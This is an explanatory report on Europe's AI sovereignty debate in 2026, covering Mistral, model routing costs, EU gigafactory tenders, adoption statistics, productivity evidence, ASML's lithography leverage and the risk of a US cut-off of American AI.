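
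Yet the scenario is only partly an argument for European suppliers. It argues that Europe is unlikely to be able to compete in language models any more, and proposes building data centres together with American companies, on terms that keep the sites under European law and guarantee access to the best models. As the host, Europe would be a partner that America can't easily do without. This might protect European users better than a weak European model would, but it would do much less for a company like Mistral.

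Frederike Kaltheuner, a critic of the scenario, called it a bet rather than a forecast. Kaltheuner wrote that people can be wrong by dismissing a real danger or by committing to one that is not real. The story dramatises only the first error. Spending €600 billion on chips that are soon out of date would be an expensive way to make the second. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that the dispute has split people who work on AI in Europe. Some believe Europe has to move faster to keep any influence, while others think this would sacrifice its safety and sovereignty.

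### The case for a good-enough model

Mistral and its supporters reply that most customers don't need the best model. Mistral publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A customer can adapt such a model to its own work without sending confidential data to an outside company. No government can switch off a copy already running in the customer's building, although it could block access to the next version.

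Mistral said in September that it supported more than 125 large companies, among them Airbus, ASML and HSBC. In February Mensch had counted more than 100. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest steady growth rather than a rush of customers after the sell-off or the June order.

Companies can also combine models by using a routing program that sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it. A law firm might use a small model for summaries and pay for a frontier model only to write the final brief. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2024 that routing between a strong model and a cheap one could cut costs by more than 85% on general tasks, with a 5% loss in performance. The saving was 35% to 45% on hard reasoning problems. Allison and Rugova would rather Europe spend public money on such systems and on open-source models than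 on trying to match the American frontier. At a conference in Paris in June, Siemens, Renault and Orange described using American, Chinese and European models side by side.

Routing can give a European model most of the tasks but a much smaller share of the spending. Suppose a task costs 1 cent on a European model and 10 cents on an American frontier model, and the European model can handle 90% of tasks. The average task then costs 1.9 cents, 81% less than if the frontier model did everything. But the American company receives more than half of the spending for doing a tenth of the tasks. And if Washington cuts off access to the frontier model, the customer has no way to do that tenth.

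Whether a model is "good enough" also depends on the job. A model that reads invoices correctly is still useful after a company in California releases a better one, but a model that defends a hospital against hackers has to keep up with whatever the hackers are using. The builders' argument is strong for routine office work, which is also what Cowork's plug-ins were designed for, and weak wherever the customer has an opponent or a competitor with a better model.

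An open-weight model doesn't have to be European. Allison and Rugova noted that Chinese models handle a large and growing share of the tasks that routing programs distribute worldwide, though they doubted that Europeans would accept them for sensitive work. For other work, a European company that wants independence from Washington can download a Chinese model, which doesn't benefit Mistral.

Demand is also uncertain. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36% of all those surveyed. But 43% said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud provider UpCloud and would benefit from a shift in demand, told Birchall that the conversation with customers had changed. Despite customers' concerns, sales of American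 AI have so far kept growing. Anthropic said that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year.

Governments have been somewhat readier to switch. Nolan reported that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, over concerns about personal data, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft. These decisions came before the June order, and Nolan connected them with distrust of the American government, without citing price or the quality of AI as reasons.

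### What Europe had funded and built by December 2026

Mistral's €3 billion was the largest sum that had clearly reached a European AI developer. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish firm EQT, co-led the round, so part of the money was public in origin. Mistral also runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, in Paris.

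The EU's public supercomputers are further along than its commercial AI. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) announced in November that JUPITER, in Germany, was among the ten most powerful in the world. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs these machines, expects a second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, in 2027. The EU has also set up 19 "AI factories" around its supercomputers to offer computing time to researchers and start-ups.

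A plan for a European research laboratory had made less progress. According to Juijn and colleagues, France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025 that they would set up the world's best-funded non-profit AI research organisation by the end of March 2026. The organisation did not exist by that date.

The gigafactories are the main test of whether Europe can build on a larger scale. On 30 July, the Commission invited bids for up to seven. It wanted €10 billion from the EU and its member states to attract €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) found that governments had committed only about €1 billion. The gigafactories will use American chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all seven together would draw about 1 gigawatt, a third of what the United States added between the two counts in *Europe 2031*.

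The EU and its member states will provide much of the public support by buying computing time from the companies that build the sites. This guarantees those companies some income, but they will still have to sell the rest of their capacity. In the United States, a single large AI laboratory can fill a data centre of this size. The Bertelsmann Stiftung pointed out that Europe has only one leading laboratory, Mistral, and recommended that gigafactories serve many smaller customers and help them put AI to use. These customers take longer to find, and banks lending to the project will want to know who they are.

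In October the Commission postponed the deadline for AI gigafactory bids to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for one of the tender's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states more time to commit money.

At least one group then announced that it would bid. The network maker Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton want to spread a single gigafactory across Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site not yet chosen (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 16 November 2026). The Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, almost two and a half years after the sell-off (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories'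 to train AI technologies*, 2026).

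## The case for using AI and supplying its hardware

A company that wants an AI tool this year can rent an American model or download a Chinese one without waiting for a European gigafactory. Several commentators argued in 2026 that Europe would gain most if its companies did this on a large scale. Europe would then rely on its position in the chip industry to protect its independence.

### Dezernat Zukunft's argument

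The German think tank Dezernat Zukunft published a detailed version of this view on 18 June, six days after the United States ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues began with the fear that the United States might cut Europe off from American AI in general and estimated what that would cost the AI companies.

The think tank assumed that these companies earn their money from white-collar workers or their employers. If the companies can sell in all the major industrial countries that cooperate with Washington on security, they have 220 million potential users and need about $800 a month from each to earn the return they expect, compared with the $46 they earn now. If they could sell only to the 70 million white-collar workers in the United States, they would need $2,400 a month from each, or $3,000 if AI eliminated a fifth of those jobs. It considered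 this implausible and concluded that American AI needs the European market.

The calculation overstates Europe's weight because the second case removes every foreign customer, not just the Europeans. If half of the 150 million workers outside the United States are European, losing them would leave 145 million users and raise the required payment from $800 to about $1,200 a month. That is a serious loss, but a company that had managed to raise the payment from $46 to $800 might also be able to raise it to $1,200.

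The best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In June, a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) cost 24 cents with the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.60 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. The argument is that customers who don't need the newest model will switch to cheaper ones once costs matter, so models are turning into a commodity, a product that people buy on price because one supplier's is as good as another's. Europe would then have little reason to build its own models.

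But if cheap open models hold prices down, the American companies won't get their $800 a month even with Europe as a customer. Their investors are in effect paying part of European users' bills, and that may not last.

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues expected Europe's economic gain to come from productivity, which depends on how widely companies use AI. They wanted policymakers to remove obstacles to data centres that run models close to their users. They also wanted more European software that makes AI easy to use, with governments as early customers. As evidence that this software is valuable, they mentioned that SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for Cursor, an AI coding tool. The February sell-off gives some reason for doubt, since investors sold software shares partly for fear that such products had become easy to copy.

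The think tank also warned that the gigafactories could become the most expensive white elephant in European industrial policy, because Mistral, almost their only possible large customer, was building its own data centres. The lack of bids by October made that warning look reasonable.

### The case against a European frontier model

Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, professors at the Brussels university VUB, argued in the Belgian daily De Standaard that Europe should not try to build its own equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos. They described the cost only as "anything but modest" and relied on two other objections.

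The first is that the best models help to build their successors and attract the best researchers, so the leaders keep pulling ahead. The professors think this explains why even Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The second is that training a leading model takes scarce American chips. A government that reserves the best AI for its own citizens is unlikely to sell foreigners the chips to build a rival. The professors consider the chip shortage the main reason China hasn't caught up.

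The second objection is stronger. *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (Dubach, 2026) also puts the delay for open models at roughly four months, citing the research group Epoch. If the leaders were extending their lead as fast as the first objection implies, the delay would probably be longer. But Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, and China has far more computing capacity than Europe.

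Ginis and colleagues want "mutual dependence" rather than full independence. Europe would negotiate guaranteed access, models that run on computers in Europe, joint safety testing, and emergency procedures that don't suddenly exclude allies. It would also acquire more things the Americans need, so that they would lose something by breaking the agreement.

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues at the think tank thought the newest models mattered mainly for cybersecurity and research, while the professors expected whoever deployed them first to build a lead in every field on which prosperity depends. The think tank has the better case for the kind of office work at issue in the February sell-off, because a law firm could run the legal plug-in on an older model if Damien Behan was right about it.

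### Whose software does AI replace?

Even if European companies adopt AI quickly, Europe as a whole may not gain from every purchase. In an invented example, a European company saves €60 a year by replacing a €100 program with a €40 American AI tool. Europe is €60 better off if the old supplier was American, but €40 worse off if it was European, because that supplier loses €100. The table adds the cases in which the new tool is European.

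| Old supplier | Supplier of the AI tool | Customer | European suppliers | Europe as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | +€60 | €0 | +€60 |
| European | American | +€60 | −€100 | −€40 |
| American | European | +€60 | +€40 | +€100 |
| European | European | +€60 | −€60 | €0 |

These figures leave out the old supplier's saved costs and anything new that the customer produces. If the European supplier no longer pays an American cloud company €15 to serve this customer, Europe's loss in the second row shrinks from €40 to €25. If it saves €15 in European wages instead, Europe gains nothing from the saving until the staff find other work. If the AI tool lets the customer produce an extra €50 worth of goods, the €40 loss becomes a €10 gain.

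At this price for American AI tools, Europe gains on balance as long as European suppliers made fewer than 60% of the replaced programs. The limit rises to 80% if the tool costs €20 and falls to 30% if it costs €70. Competition from open models therefore helps Europe by lowering prices, even when companies choose an American product.

European suppliers probably account for less than 60% of the software that European companies use, because American firms hold so much of the market. But European software companies also have customers abroad. When an American firm drops SAP for Claude, Europe loses the whole €100 and no European customer saves anything. Investors sold both American and European suppliers in February, so the sell-off doesn't show which row of the table will be most common.

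### How many European companies use AI

In 2025, the latest year with an EU-wide figure, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 7.7% for 2021, along with the highest and lowest national figures for 2025. Several national statistics offices have since published 2026 results, all showing a large increase.

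| Share of companies using AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | – |
| Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% |
| EU | 20% | – |
| Czechia | 18% | 35% |
| Latvia | 12% | 18.5% |
| Poland | 8.4% | – |
| Romania | 5.2% | – |

The 2026 figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Czech Statistical Office's *ICT in enterprises* (2026) and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

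Czechia's share nearly doubled in a year. It ranked 17th in the EU in 2025, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *AI v Česku* (2026). *AI in European firms* (Moučka and Vivodíková, 2026), an analysis for the Czech National Bank, placed the country above the EU average, but it used an average of 14.6%. Czechia was slightly below Eurostat's average of 20%.

Large companies use AI much more than small ones. The EU row below comes from Moučka and Vivodíková, and the other two rows come from the national offices.

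| Share using AI | Small (10–49 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | under 20% | about 30% | over 50% |
| Czechia, 2026 | 30% | 50% | 74% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% |

Latvia's large companies use AI almost as often as Czechia's, but its small ones use it only half as often. Moučka and Vivodíková suggest that the cost of AI and the difficulty of fitting it into existing work hold back small and medium-sized firms. A tool like Cowork, which needs a subscription and a folder of files, might reduce both obstacles.

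However, a company can count as using AI even if it uses it very little. Prague Daily News' *Nearly 75% of Large Firms in the Czech Republic Use AI* (2026) reported that 31% of Czech businesses used AI to generate text, code or speech, while only 8% used machine learning to analyse data. Only 17% used paid cloud tools with generative AI, which is at most about half of the businesses that used any AI. Moučka and Vivodíková found that EU manufacturers used AI mostly for administration, marketing and accounting, and less in production. AI competes with rented software for those office tasks.

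Other surveys produce higher figures because their questions and samples differ. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* described a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies used AI or "algorithmic management", often only experimentally. The European Investment Bank's survey is more useful for comparing Europe with the United States. Its *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025) put the share of firms using generative AI at 37% in the EU and 36% in the United States. Although adoption was similar, American firms made more use of AI in customer service, internal processes, marketing and human resources.

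### Does AI make these companies more productive?

On 7 December, Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026) reported a survey in which only 21% of EU companies using generative AI already saw benefits. Many expected it to cut costs rather than raise sales. If companies save money by cancelling software, part of one European company's gain may be another's loss, as in the example above, a problem that higher output doesn't create.

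Customers are also asking whether the tools are worth their price. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI wake-up call*, reported from the VivaTech conference in Paris that OpenAI was receiving many such questions about agents. Schneider Electric, the French electrical equipment maker, had made AI training compulsory for its 160,000 employees and was backing only trials that had a clear business case and could be expanded.

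The EIB attributes about 12% of the increase in EU firms' productivity since 2019 to AI. If productivity rose 5% over the period, for example, AI would account for 0.6 percentage points. If a fifth of companies used AI and they were of average size, each would have become about 3% more productive from AI. In fact, companies that use AI are larger than average and produce more than a fifth of output, so the gain per company would be smaller. Nearly all of this growth came before agents like Cowork were on sale.

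Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, also found a link, in a study for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. The study used data on AI use in European countries from 2021 to 2025 and a fixed-effects regression. In simplified form, this kind of model is:

productivity = fixed level + b × AI use + other influences

The fixed level accounts for permanent differences, such as Denmark having been more productive than Romania all along. The number b then measures whether productivity rose more where AI use rose more. Colajanni found that it did, and the relationship was statistically significant. It was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which are quite different from drafting contracts in Cowork.

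This method can't rule out that companies use more AI because their business is improving and they have more money to spend. They may also be hiring better managers or buying new machines. Moučka and Vivodíková mention low profits as one possible reason why manufacturers and shops use less AI. The Czech National Bank nevertheless raised its forecast for Czech labour productivity slightly because of AI, based on its experts' judgement.

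Europe also bought most of its earlier information technology from the United States. Dubach describes the American economist Paul Krugman's argument that the big benefits came from applying this technology, and that Europe did this well. Europe's output per hour, measured at current prices and adjusted for the cost of living, was about 86% of the American level in 2000 and is about 87% now.

At constant prices, however, American productivity grew much faster. Suppose an American worker makes ten programs a year that sell for €100 each, and later makes 20 that sell for €50 each. The worker's output doubles at constant prices but stays at €1,000 at current prices. A European who makes €1,000 worth of machine parts can now buy 20 programs instead of ten. Krugman's critics reply that American companies kept much of the gain as profit instead of cutting prices. How much European users gain from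 AI will also depend on whether companies cut prices, and competition from open models is a reason to be hopeful.

### Why ASML is hard to replace

The argument for supplying hardware rests mainly on ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the smallest circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion. *The grand delusion* (Lewis, 2026), a paper from the think tank MCC Brussels, also treats such "chokepoints", rather than digital sovereignty, as a source of power.

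A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon disc coated with light-sensitive material. A standard formula gives the size of the smallest detail it can print:

smallest detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the production process. With k at 0.3, an older machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and an aperture of 1.35 prints details of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine using it prints details of about 12 nanometres even with an aperture of only 0.33. The newest "High-NA" version has an aperture of 0.55 and prints details of about 7 nanometres. Chip makers can get finer patterns from the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and ruins more chips.

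Producing and steering EUV light is difficult. The machine fires a powerful laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second, and each drop turns into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The German companies Trumpf and Zeiss supply the lasers and the mirrors, respectively.

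A competitor would have to master all of this and then persuade chip makers to trust its machine in factories that run day and night. ASML took more than a decade to go from its first prototypes to mass production. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that make older kinds of lithography machine, never brought an EUV machine to market.

### The limits of that leverage

ASML's machines also contain American technology. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed their light source. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington can restrict foreign-made products that use certain American technology. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues acknowledge that the United States was already using its influence in 2019 to stop ASML selling EUV machines to China, and they want Europe to strengthen its position elsewhere in the hardware supply chain too.

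So far, this leverage has served American policy at least as much as European policy. *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, argued that the Dutch ban on selling ASML's most advanced machines to China exposed the limits of European sovereignty.

If Washington cut Europe off from AI, the Netherlands could respond by stopping ASML's deliveries, including those to American factories. Dubach thinks this possibility makes a cut-off less likely. But the Dutch response would take effect much more slowly, because an AI company can disable a model within hours, while a chip factory can keep using the machines it already has. Stopping repairs and spare parts would hurt factories sooner than stopping new machines, though still not immediately.

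An export ban on ASML's machines long enough to worry the US government would also hurt Europe by leaving its data centres with fewer AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC, which needs the machines, has about 70% of the market for making chips that other companies design. Nvidia earns 80% to 90% of the revenue from specialised AI chips, and European data centres are among its customers.

### Could Washington cut European users off?

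Even if American AI companies can't afford to lose Europe, the US government can order a cut-off, as it did in June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it lost sales of the two models in the US as well as abroad, but neither its objections nor its losses prevented the order.

But the episode doesn't refute everything the think tank wrote. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues accepted that Washington could delay access to the most capable models, and argued only that it couldn't withdraw American AI in general. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, and the two withdrawn ones had earned very little by then, so the order is weak evidence of how the government would act if most of an industry's foreign revenue were at stake.

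The US government might well hesitate in that case, because the losses would reach American investors and the wider economy. It has also reversed itself over relations with allies. In January 2025 it adopted a rule that gave ten EU countries unrestricted access to AI computing power and limited access for the other 17. It withdrew the rule that May, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

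The United States would lose much less revenue by cutting off one small country than by cutting off all of Europe. A country with 2 million white-collar workers has less than 1% of the 220 million potential users in the think tank's calculation, but its businesses could lose tools they use every day. The potential loss of revenue protects Europe only if Washington has to treat it as a single market, which is a reason for countries the size of Czechia to want the EU to negotiate for them.

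Peter DeSantis of Amazon told Nolan that no country, including the United States, has fully sovereign infrastructure. He recommended keeping sensitive data at home and using large shared data centres, in which Amazon sells space. Following his advice would help with privacy, but an American company would still have to obey an American order.

Dubach compares dependence on foreign technology with the risk of a flood, since nobody decides on flood insurance by looking at an average year. The company in the earlier example could insure itself by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own computers. If that costs €10 a year, the company still saves €50. If there is a one-in-20 chance each year of a cut-off that would cost the company €400, the expected loss is €20 a year, so the backup is worth having if it prevents at least half of that loss. A legal team that keeps its contract rules in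 a text file should be able to move them to another model fairly easily. The company would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and later versions of the model, but it could keep working while it looked for them.
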